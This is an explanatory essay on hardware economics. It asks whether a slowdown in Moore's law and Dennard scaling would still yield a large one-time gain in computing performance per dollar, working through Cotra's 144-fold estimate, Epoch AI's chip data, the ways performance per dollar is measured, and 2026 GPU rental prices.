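# Would the end of exponential growth in computing power still bring a large one-time gain in performance per dollar?

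## What would end, and what a one-time gain would be

Performance per dollar, the computing speed that a dollar buys, has grown roughly exponentially for most of a century. The first electric computers, in the 1940s, used mechanical relays. Vacuum tubes replaced the relays, transistors replaced the tubes by the 1960s, and engineers then began to put many transistors on one chip. Each change made computing cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient, as the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) recounts. If this growth now stops, hardware could still improve a good deal, because designers could tailor chips more closely to specific tasks and manufacturers could sell them for less. These changes would raise performance per dollar once, without restarting exponential growth. The size of that gain matters to people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence,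 since AI systems need enormous amounts of computing.

### The hardware

A transistor is a very small electrical switch in which a weak signal at one terminal controls whether current can pass between two others. A chip is a piece of silicon with many transistors wired into circuits that store numbers and do arithmetic. Nvidia's flagship AI processors contain up to 208 billion transistors and cost around $30,000 each, according to Jacobs in *The microchip era may be ending*.

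Nvidia designs its chips but pays another company, usually the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, to make them in a factory called a fab. Path to Staff's *Unpacking AI*, an engineer's newsletter, puts the cost of a fab at up to $20 billion, which manufacturers have to recover through the price of the chips.

A central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer. It can run any program and works through most of them largely step by step. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, was first made to draw images for video games. Drawing requires multiplying large tables of numbers, and most parts of that calculation do not depend on each other, so a GPU does thousands of them at the same time. Training a neural network takes mostly the same arithmetic, so GPUs became the main hardware for AI. The term "AI accelerator" covers both GPUs and chips designed only for AI, such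 as Google's TPU.

Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a chip can do per second on numbers with a fractional part. This speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses a 32-bit format, which is precise to about seven significant digits. Newer chips run much faster in shorter, less precise formats.

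### Three trends that people run together

In everyday use, "Moore's law" refers to all progress in computing, which includes at least three separate trends: how many transistors fit on a chip, how fast and efficiently each one switches, and how much computing a dollar buys.

Moore's law proper is about the number of transistors on a chip, but Gordon Moore's original claim was also about cost. Adding components to a circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also makes the circuit more likely to be defective. Beyond some point, the defects cost more than the extra components save, so at any time there is a number of components per circuit that minimizes the cost of each one. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) put that number at 50, observed that it had been doubling about every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000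 by 1975. Moore, then head of research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, also expected the manufacturing cost of a component to fall to a tenth within five years. The version most people know, that the transistor count doubles every two years, leaves out cost.

Dennard scaling is about speed and energy. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, κ. For one generation of chips κ was typically 1.4. About twice as many transistors (κ²) then fit in the same area, each switches 1.4 times as fast (κ), and the energy of each switch falls by κ³, or about 2.7 times. The heat from a given area of chip is the product of the three:

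κ² transistors × κ switches per second × 1/κ³ energy per switch = 1

A new generation of chips could do about 2.8 times as much work as the last (2 × 1.4) at the same power and about the same cost.

This ended because a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers take off the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. The National Research Council explains that designers could ignore leakage when thresholds were around 800 millivolts. In the early 2000s it began to add noticeably to chips' power use, and designers nearly stopped lowering voltages. At a fixed voltage, the energy of a switch falls only by a factor of κ per generation, so a full chip at full speed would give off twice the heat of its predecessor. With heat held constant, the gain per generation drops from about 2.8-fold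 to 1.4-fold. Clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, levelled off around 2005, as Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) noted, and manufacturers started putting several slower processors on one chip instead of a single faster one.

Performance per dollar can rise in two ways, which *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on hardware forecasting, calls "better" (more speed for the same price) and "cheaper" (the same speed for a lower price). The second needs no engineering. The research group Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar spent on the chip bought about a quarter more computing in 2025 than in 2023.

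Dennard scaling failed around 2005, but transistor counts kept growing for another two decades, if less quickly than before. Designers made this possible by holding clock speeds down and spreading the work over more processors. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rules extra transistors would eventually melt the chip, which is right if every transistor keeps switching as fast as it can. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, plots the transistors on CPUs from 1975 to 2025 and finds Moore's law "definitely slowing".

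The magazine Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reported in 2023 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011 and had risen since. Moore's own criterion included price, so by that standard his law was over by then. Yet Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. If both estimates are roughly right, much of that gain must have come from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. This fits Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which credits specialised design and shorter number formats alongside better manufacturing.

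Performance per dollar can also stall while engineering progress continues. In Epoch AI's data, it barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending still went to one generation of Nvidia chips, then rose steeply as spending shifted to the next generation. A flat year or two is therefore weak evidence that growth has ended.

### Why forecasters of AI count dollars

Developers train a large AI model in one long computation, and more computing has generally produced more capable models. A rough identity gives the amount available:

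training compute = money spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × running time × share of peak speed achieved

Chips can run only so much closer to their peak speed, and training runs can get only so much longer. Asterisk put the share of peak speed at 30 to 75 per cent, and noted that training runs already lasted months and that firms may not find it profitable to spend years on a single model. Most long-run growth in training compute therefore has to come from higher spending and better performance per dollar.

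Recent growth in computing power has come mostly from spending. Buyers of the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks spent about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold rise. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold in a quarter grew about fortyfold. Spending can't keep growing this fast. Six of the biggest data-centre operators were already on track to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, twice the record they had set the year before, according to an MIT Technology Review analysis summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). In her 2020 forecast of AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would top out at around 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, further growth in computing power will depend mostly on performance per dollar.

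AI also gets cheaper for reasons other than better hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks had been falling five- to tenfold per year, and attributed this to better algorithms and economic forces as well as to hardware. Hardware performance per dollar has grown far more slowly. So if hardware stopped improving, better algorithms and economic forces would still make AI cheaper.

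### A growth rate and a level

A trend has a growth rate, which forecasters usually state as a doubling time. A one-time gain has a size. To compare them, convert the gain into doublings and ask how long the old trend would have needed:

years of the old trend = doubling time × log₂(gain)

A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings. With a doubling time of 2.2 years, which is within the range Epoch AI gives for recent AI chips, that equals about 7.3 years of the old trend. A twentyfold gain would add only another 2.2 years.

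A one-time gain makes up for fewer years of progress when the trend that ended was faster. If performance per dollar had been doubling every 1.7 years, a tenfold gain would equal 5.6 years of progress. If it had been doubling every three years, the same gain would equal ten. This is easy to overlook because a tenfold gain sounds larger than the equivalent several years of progress at the earlier rate.

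### Three readings of the question

Whether the end of growth would still bring a large gain depends on what one compares the gain with and how suddenly it must arrive. One can ask whether a dollar will ever buy ten times the computing power it buys now, whether the gain would lift hardware above the path the old trend would have taken, or whether the tenfold gain would arrive within a few years. The table works through three invented cases, with an old trend that doubles performance per dollar every 2.2 years.

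| Case | Gain over today's level | Level relative to the old trend at that date | Step change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold within 2 years | 10 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Tenfold, spread evenly over 10 years | 10 | 0.43 | No |
| Hundredfold, spread evenly over 10 years | 100 | 4.3 | No |

In the middle case, hardware ends up ten times better than today's but less than half as good as it would have been if the old trend had continued. The 144-fold gain over about twenty years that Cotra sketched would likewise be large compared with today's level but slower than the growth it would replace.

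The comparison with the old trend is also awkward because its answer changes over time. In the first case, hardware is 5.3 times ahead after two years, but an exponential trend halves that lead every 2.2 years and erases it about 7.3 years after the start. Continued exponential growth eventually overtakes any one-time gain, so on this reading the answer is always no over a long enough period.

From here on, "gain" means a gain over today's level, reported with the time it would take to arrive. That gain determines how much computing a fixed budget can eventually buy, and the timing lets a reader work out the other two comparisons. Measuring this way risks double counting, because specialised design already accounts for part of the growth of recent years. A future gain should include only the specialisation that designers have not yet used.

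"The end" may mean that performance per dollar stays flat apart from the one-time gain, or that it takes much longer to double. The evidence on transistors so far looks more like the second. Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, said at the end of 2023 that doubling now took closer to three years, according to *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*, a Bulgarian business article from Money.bg. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) expected software, algorithms and chip design to bring substantial gains after Moore's law, but "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" ones, with diminishing returns.

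If the doubling time went from 2.2 years to five, a decade would bring a fourfold improvement instead of a 23-fold one, and most people in the industry would say that the old era had ended. The slower trend would still deliver a tenfold improvement in about 17 years without any one-time gain. If growth stopped completely, a tenfold gain would have to come entirely from better designs, new kinds of hardware, lower prices or longer use of each machine.

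## An estimate built from separate factors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the gains in performance per dollar that better designs, lower prices and longer use could each bring. The estimate was part of her forecast of when someone could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. Her report's appendix "Room for improvements to silicon chips in the medium term" lists the gains she could foresee without new kinds of hardware. Lennart Heim summarises them in *Transformative AI and Compute* as five factors, which multiply to a gain of about 144-fold over roughly 20 years.

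| Source of the gain | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 | 18 |
| Chip makers spread research costs over longer product cycles | 2 | 36 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over longer use | 2 | 72 |
| Economies of scale, greater specialisation, more intense optimisation | 2 | 144 |

In passages of the report that Hadshar (2023) quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected the sixfold gain from deep-learning chips within five to ten years and called it a one-time improvement. The gain seems to have two parts. Cotra estimated that moving data accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of a GPU, and thought that chips with more localised memory could cut the total cost to about a third. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 would give another factor of two.

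The other savings come from slower change. If a chip design stays on sale longer, the maker has more time to recover the cost of developing it, and competition should push the price down. If better chips arrive less often, buyers can also use each chip for more years before it becomes obsolete.

Using a chip for longer does not raise its performance per dollar, measured as FLOP/s per dollar of hardware. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes Cotra's quantity as the amortised cost of computation, which is a chip's price divided by all the work it does in its life. A chip that runs for six years instead of three does twice the work at the same speed. Measured in FLOP/s per dollar, Cotra's estimate is 72-fold.

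In her full model, Cotra let performance per dollar rise by six orders of magnitude before levelling off. The 144-fold gain covers a little over two of them. The remaining factor of about 7,000 would have to come from improvements to silicon that she could not foresee, or from something more exotic, such as optical computing.

### Better, then cheaper

Heim takes the list to mean that hardware will first get better and then get cheaper. While engineers keep finding large improvements, buyers pay for a new design every year or two and soon replace it. Once those improvements stop, makers and buyers can both spread their costs over a longer period, so the halt in technical progress would itself bring some savings.

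This is a reasonable argument, but the savings would come slowly. A buyer has to run a chip for six years to get six years of work from it, and a maker learns that a design will sell for longer only when no better one replaces it. In a discussion under Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Heim found it plausible that hardware would get cheaper in this way but had no strong view.

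The order also matters because the industry may not be able to get both gains at once. Benjamin Todd, in an online exchange about AI forecasts, guessed that steady hardware gains need exponentially growing spending on chip research, and that they would drop to near zero if that spending levelled off. If Todd is right, the threefold gain from transistors requires heavy research, while the twofold saving on research requires makers to slow down. The industry could then get one gain after the other, though only the saving is left if transistor progress has already ended.

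### The pace of a 144-fold gain

A 144-fold gain is about 7.2 doublings, so over 20 years performance per dollar would double every 2.8 years. Cotra assumed a doubling every 2.5 years in her model, which would give a 256-fold gain. Her list of foreseeable improvements therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain she assumed. Those improvements look like a slightly slower version of the trend rather than a one-time jump.

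Cotra estimated that performance per dollar doubled every three to four years from 2008 to 2018, which would give a 32- to 100-fold gain over two decades. She assumed a faster rate for her forecast, partly because the older, quicker trend had lasted much longer and had survived several changes of hardware, and partly because an adviser told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on the V100.

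Without the transistor gain, the product falls from 144 to 48, which is a doubling every 3.6 years, about the pace of 2008 to 2018. Removing the gain from longer use as well leaves a factor of 24, or a doubling every 4.4 years. So even with no further progress in transistors, Cotra's numbers imply that FLOP/s per dollar would grow more than tenfold over two decades.

None of the five factors is a step change by itself. The largest is sixfold, and to reach tenfold within a few years it would have to coincide with one of the price savings, which mostly come only after progress slows. Heim's order of gains doesn't produce a jump either. If the 18-fold gain from transistors and chip design took the first ten years and the eightfold saving took the next ten, performance per dollar would double every 2.4 years in the first decade and every 3.3 years in the second.

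The estimate is also several years old. If the 144-fold gain had arrived at an even rate from 2020, the gain over the first six years would have been a factor of 4.4, leaving a factor of about 32 still to come. The remaining gain may be smaller than that, because Cotra expected the gain from chip design to come early, and Rahman attributes part of the progress so far to shorter number formats.

### When to multiply

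Gains can be multiplied when each one applies to everything that remains after the others. For example, a chip that is three times as fast and sells for half the price gives six times the performance per dollar.

Many improvements affect only part of the cost, however. If a component makes up a share s of the total and becomes k times cheaper, then:

new total cost ÷ old total cost = 1 − s + s/k

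Suppose $100 of AI computing consists of $80 for hardware and $20 for electricity (the numbers are invented). Cotra's three twofold savings would together cut the hardware cost eightfold, to $10. The total would fall to $30, so performance per dollar would rise 3.3-fold. Even free hardware would give only a fivefold gain, because the electricity would still cost $20.

In this example, electricity starts as a fifth of the cost and ends as two-thirds of it. Cotra similarly thought that energy could become the dominant cost of computing once hardware was cheap enough. After that, further savings would depend mainly on how much work a chip does per unit of energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that current chip technology could become about 200 times more energy efficient. That is close to Cotra's estimate of 144,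 but does not confirm it, because it measures operations per joule rather than performance per dollar.

The same formula casts some doubt on the threefold saving from communication. Cotra wrote of bringing the cost of communication more in line with the cost of arithmetic. If that means making them equal, and communication starts at 75 per cent of the cost of a $100 GPU, then its cost falls from $75 to $25 and the total falls to $50, a twofold saving. At the ends of her range, 70 and 80 per cent, the saving is 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold. A threefold saving would require communication to become six times cheaper if its share is 80 per cent and 21 times cheaper if its share is 70 per cent. Replacing the three with a two lowers the product from 144 to 96.

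The savings from spreading research costs over more chips are limited in a similar way. Even if makers could spread those costs over an unlimited number of chips, the price would halve only if research had made up half of it. If each design sold only twice as many chips, research would need to have been the entire price.

### Counting a saving twice

Two factors can also overlap. For instance, the last twofold factor in Cotra's list includes greater specialisation, which is also the source of the sixfold gain from deep-learning chips, so the estimate may include some of the same improvement twice.

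Longer product cycles and longer use overlap in a less obvious way. In another invented case, data centres run three million chips and replace each one after three years, so they buy a million a year. The maker spends $10 billion developing a new design every year and $10,000 making each chip. Leaving out profit, a chip has to sell for $20,000, or about $6,700 per year of use.

If each design stays on sale for two years, it sells two million chips, the research cost per chip falls to $5,000, and the price falls to $15,000. If buyers also keep each chip for six years, the cost per year of use seems to fall to $2,500, which would be a 2.7-fold gain.

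But data centres that keep their chips for six years need only half a million new ones a year, so a design again sells one million chips over its two years on sale. The research cost per chip goes back to $10,000 and the price to $20,000, which makes a year of use cost about $3,300. The real gain is a factor of two, because keeping chips longer reduces sales per design and so cancels the saving on research that came from higher sales.

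This assumes that data centres do not expand. If cheaper computing led them to run more chips, each design would sell more units, which would restore some of the saving on research. Without such growth, Cotra's two factors could partly or fully cancel each other out in the same way. If the research saving disappeared completely, the product would fall from 144 to 72.

### Criticism and revision

Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and said she had neither read the chip industry's detailed technical forecasts nor interviewed any hardware experts. Heim thought the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of Cotra's model, although Cotra said she had spent even less time on algorithmic progress.

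Barnett gave about an 80 per cent chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. The end of Dennard scaling had slowed progress, and Barnett saw little reason to expect engineers to find a faster path again, so a doubling every three to four years, or something slower, seemed more likely. One commenter replied that general computing prices are the wrong comparison, because specialised chips, better networking and shorter number formats could make the price of AI computing fall faster, though perhaps only for ten years or so. The sixfold gain on Cotra's list comes from improvements like these.

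Another commenter pointed out that the cost of a fab had been doubling about every four years. At that rate, by about 2080 a single fab would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year. Part of the past trend may therefore have come from rising investment, which has to slow at some point. But a third commenter noted that each new fab had also been more productive, so the cost per chip had stayed fairly steady.

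In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, a related question. Hadshar calculates that their median answers imply the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. At that rate, performance per dollar would grow about 29-fold over 20 years. This forecast is weak evidence against Cotra, because the question was about the retail price of widely used processors and left out most savings specific to AI. Several forecasters also relied on outdated prices, and by 2023 chips already offered more computing per dollar than the group's median forecast for 2024.

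In 2022, Cotra changed the starting point in the hardware part of her model but not the rate. The A100 gave two to three times as much computing per dollar as the V100 she had used as her reference. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed. Developers were achieving about half of a chip's peak speed, up from a third. Multiplied together, these corrections come to a factor of six to 14.

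That is about as large as the one-time gains at issue, and only the A100 was a better chip. Anyone who applies the 144-fold estimate has to say which chip and price it starts from. For example, a forecaster who starts from the price large companies already pay can't count the fall from the rental price as a future gain.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that Cotra had been fairly close on hardware prices between 2020 and 2025. Her large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year when she had expected about 30 per cent. Among the earlier critics it reviews, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a single fixed value for how quickly computing prices halve. The blogger nostalgebraist had argued that the whole model amounted to assuming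 that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten found this unpersuasive because a forecast can be useful even if it depends on background assumptions, and it expected transformative AI to arrive before Moore's law broke down anyway.

Cotra's good record on prices comes from years when chips were still improving quickly. It gives some support to her numbers for transistors and chip design, but it can't be used to test her estimate of the savings from longer product cycles and longer use, because those savings depend on a slowdown that had not yet happened.

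## Measuring performance per dollar

Most of the corrections Cotra made to her starting point in 2022 were about which price she should have used and what share of a chip's peak speed developers get. There are several reasonable ways to measure both speed and price, and the choice matters less for a growth rate than for a level. If a method overstates speed by the same 50% every year, the growth rate is still correct. But switching methods halfway through a series can look just like a one-time gain.

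### Which speed

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it would do per second if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Manufacturers publish it, so most series use it, including Epoch AI's dataset of more than 180 AI accelerators. In practice the units often wait for data, and how long they wait depends on the software, the memory and the network between chips. The forecasting group AI Impacts guessed in *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) that peak speed exceeds achieved speed by a roughly constant factor, in which case both follow the same trend. But the factor isn't always constant. The higher share of peak speed in Cotra's revision meant 1.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar, a gain that a series based on peak speed would miss.

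Speed also depends on the number format. In the data that AI Impacts collected, GPUs kept getting cheaper per 32-bit operation, but 64-bit performance per dollar got markedly worse over five years. Some chips ran 64-bit arithmetic up to 32 times more slowly than 32-bit arithmetic. Designers were probably giving up 64-bit speed, which few GPU buyers needed, to get more 32-bit speed.

One way round this is to fix the format, as Our World in Data does. That makes old and new chips comparable but leaves out much of what AI developers gained by moving to shorter formats. Epoch AI takes another approach in its newest series and uses Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

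TPP = peak operations per second × bits per number

Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 gets twice as many operations per second from the same chip, but its TPP is 16,000 trillion either way. So the factor of two that Cotra expected from 8-bit numbers would not show up in a TPP series. A shorter format raises a chip's TPP only if halving the bits more than doubles its speed.

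Whether TPP is the right measure depends on the question. If a model trains equally well in 8 bits, the doubling saves its developer money. But developers can halve the number of bits only a few more times, and TPP shows how much of the improvement doesn't depend on this.

### Which dollars

The simplest price to use is the manufacturer's launch price, but it is often missing, and buyers may pay a different amount. AI Impacts used launch prices for one of its series. For another, it used the prices listed at each date by Passmark, a website of benchmark results, so a fall in an old chip's price could count as progress. Epoch AI uses reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders to estimate what buyers paid. However, it gives each chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for the whole period, so its series would mostly miss later price cuts on existing chips, which are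 one way a one-time gain could arrive.

Epoch AI's prices cover only the card or module that holds the processor, but buyers also need a server to put it in. In 2026 sellers were asking about $324,000 for a new server with eight H100s, or $40,555 per chip, according to Hashrate Index's *Announcement*. Epoch AI's estimate for the chip alone was $26,000 in 2025. Part of the gap comes from timing. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that memory became much more expensive in early 2026 and that server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose. If the chip accounts for $26,000 of the $40,555 and everything else stays the same, making the chip ten times cheaper makes the server only 2.4 times cheaper. The costs of a data centre's buildings, cooling and electricity reduce the gain further.

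Most series also correct for inflation. There is no good price index for AI hardware and services as a whole, so Our World in Data uses US consumer prices, which show what else the money could have bought. The correction is small over a few years. In Epoch AI's series, performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year with the correction and 45 per cent without it.

### From adding machines to GPUs

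The longest series starts with clerks who added columns of figures by hand. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices. Its unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus linked addition time for the early machines to a formula that also included features such as memory, and then to standard test programs for recent computers.

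An index chained together like this could drift over time. To check, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this test, while the chained index gave a figure of 410 billion, a very small difference over such a large range.

By 2006, the cost of a unit of computing power had fallen about seven-trillion-fold after inflation. Measured against wages, which rose over the same period, it had fallen 73-trillion-fold. Nearly all of this decline happened after a break in the trend around 1944. Performance per dollar has grown quickly but unevenly since then, with a slow stretch in the 1970s that Nordhaus could not explain.

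Shorter comparisons are less reliable. Nordhaus compared two sets of PC tests on the same 30 computers over 11 months. Performance per dollar rose at an annual rate of 27 per cent on one and 46 per cent on the other, and the publishers of the tests could not explain the difference.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four long-run datasets, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's, and concluded that performance per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century. Two of the datasets drew on the same older collection of machines, so the four are not fully independent. AI Impacts found that growth was much slower from about 2011 to 2017, at tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Peak 32-bit speed at launch prices and Passmark's test scores at current prices gave similar results.

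Neither of these series slowed down during the period it covered. The slowdown appears only in comparison with the older figures, which came from different machines and tests, and AI Impacts accepted that this might explain some of the difference. The data were also messy enough that the researchers kept getting unbelievable results and searching for the errors behind them. They warned that the remaining errors were probably ones that gave believable results.

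### The slowdown in processors

The evidence of a slowdown is firmer for CPUs. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) builds two kinds of price index from Intel's price lists for desktop processors from 1996 to 2014. A matched-model index tracks the price of identical models from one list to the next. A hedonic index uses a regression to explain each model's price by the date of the list and by features such as clock rate, number of cores, memory and power use. The effect of the date is the change in price for a processor with the same features.

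Flamm's preferred hedonic index fell by 71.5 per cent a year from 1998 to 2001, by 49.6 per cent a year from 2001 to 2004, and by only 9.6 per cent a year over the next two years. Prices then fell faster for a while as Intel replaced its product line, but from late 2010 to mid-2014 they fell by just 3.5 per cent a year. The matched-model index and the US government's index for microprocessors show much the same pattern.

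Dividing speed by price is simpler, but a measure based only on speed can mislead, as Flamm showed with a simulated market. In the simulation, the cost of making any given chip fell by $10 between two periods, and chips also became faster. A regression that included the relevant features correctly estimated the $10 drop. A regression that included only speed and date estimated a drop of about $75, because it attributed the effect of the missing features to the passage of time.

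This is a good reason to prefer a hedonic index for measuring innovation, but it is less relevant to someone who wants to train an AI model and cares mainly about arithmetic. An index for desktop processors gives weight to features, such as built-in graphics, that are useless to such a buyer. It also measures prices rather than costs. Flamm pointed out that Intel might have stopped passing some of its savings on to customers, in which case manufacturing improved faster than the index suggests.

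Even when one kind of chip improves more slowly, computing as a whole also may not, because buyers can switch to another kind. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) accounts for new types of chip and cloud computing, and finds that the cost of computation kept falling at its long-run rate until the mid-2010s, although Intel's desktop processors had by then been improving slowly for several years.

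### AI chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, considerably faster than most earlier studies had found for GPUs. Epoch AI has also estimated the trend for AI chips at 37 per cent a year, but its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), now gives 49 per cent a year since 2023, based on the series that uses TPP.

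The table converts the main results into doubling times.

| Series | What it follows | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard tasks, all computers | 1945–1955 | 1.5 |
| Nordhaus | Same | 1975–1985 | 3.2 |
| Nordhaus | Same | 1985–1995 | 0.9 |
| AI Impacts | Operations per second, mixed datasets | Quarter-century to 2015 | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts | Peak 32-bit speed and test scores, GPUs | About 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 |
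| Flamm | Quality-adjusted price, Intel desktop CPUs | 1998–2001 | 0.6 |
| Flamm | Same | 2010–2014 | 19 |
| Epoch AI | Peak speed, machine-learning GPUs | 2022 study | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI | TPP, average AI chip bought | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

The newest series differs from the others in that it measures what people bought rather than what was on sale. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by the money spent on them:

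performance per dollar = Σ (TPP of each chip × number sold) ÷ Σ (price of each chip × number sold)

This equals the average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. The calculation for the last quarter of 2025 is below, with the H100's performance per dollar at its 2025 price set to 1.

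| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending ($ billion) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives an average of 2.3. The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92, so the average rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years.

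That works out at about 40 per cent a year. The 49 per cent figure comes from a trend line through all 12 quarters, and the first quarter lies well above that line. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent, which includes both figures. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100 per cent a year after that. Three years of data covering a single change of generation are not enough to establish a long-run rate.

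A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the faster rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is again a doubling every 1.7 years, although the comparison uses only two chips.

The TPU v6e has the highest score in the table, 5.88, partly because of how Epoch AI estimates prices. Google did not sell its TPUs during this period, so Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips it uses the market price, which includes Nvidia's profit. If Google had sold the v6e for 2.5 times what it pays, the chip would have scored about the same as the GB300. Amazon's Trainium2 has the same pricing advantage.

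If every buyer could have got the v6e at Google's cost, the average in the last quarter of 2025 would have been 2.5 times as high, without any improvement in chips. So when spending shifts from Nvidia to chips that the big cloud companies design for themselves, the average rises partly because Nvidia no longer collects a profit on that spending.

### Rental prices in 2026

Many developers rent their chips. Rent pays for an amount of work rather than a speed:

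operations per dollar = operations per second × 3,600 ÷ hourly rent

The price of renting a chip covers the server, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit as well as the chip itself, so rents can move quite differently from purchase prices. In 2017, AI Impacts noted that the rent for one type of cloud server had nearly halved in two and a half years, a faster improvement than it found for purchased GPUs.

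The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. A dollar of rent therefore bought 28 per cent less computing on the same chip.

Published figures for the rise over the whole year disagree. A Russian news report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), put the increase since January at 143 per cent for the H200, 111 per cent for the newer B200, 54 per cent for the H100 and 9 per cent for the old A100. Asianet Newsable gave 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. Both took their figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which took them from a price index run by the company Ornn.

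At least part of the disagreement seems to be a mix-up. Asianet Newsable reports that rents were 9 to 143 per cent above a schedule on which chips lose their value evenly over six years, while the Russian report gives the same two numbers as the rise since January. Andreessen Horowitz is also not a neutral party, because its crypto arm announced an investment in Ornn in *Investing in Ornn*.

Another index provider, Silicon Data, shows a much smaller rise for the newest chips. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that Silicon Data's hourly price for the B200 rose 10 to 20 per cent, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. Its H100 price rose from just under $2 to nearly $3. Ornn's rise for the B200 is so large mainly because it started from a low price. The investor Tunguz quotes Ornn's B200 price at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April.

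The two indexes also measure different things. Ornn uses only completed rentals on the spot market (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*), where prices can swing a lot in a few weeks. In late May the Ornn and Silicon Data prices for an H100 were almost identical, at about $2.63, according to the unofficial guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. Silicon Data's price had risen steadily, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and come back down, so measuring the change from that peak would have given a very different result.

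Advertised prices also differ from what renters pay. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). According to SemiAnalysis, advertised prices often change only after contract prices do, and contracts account for most rentals by value.

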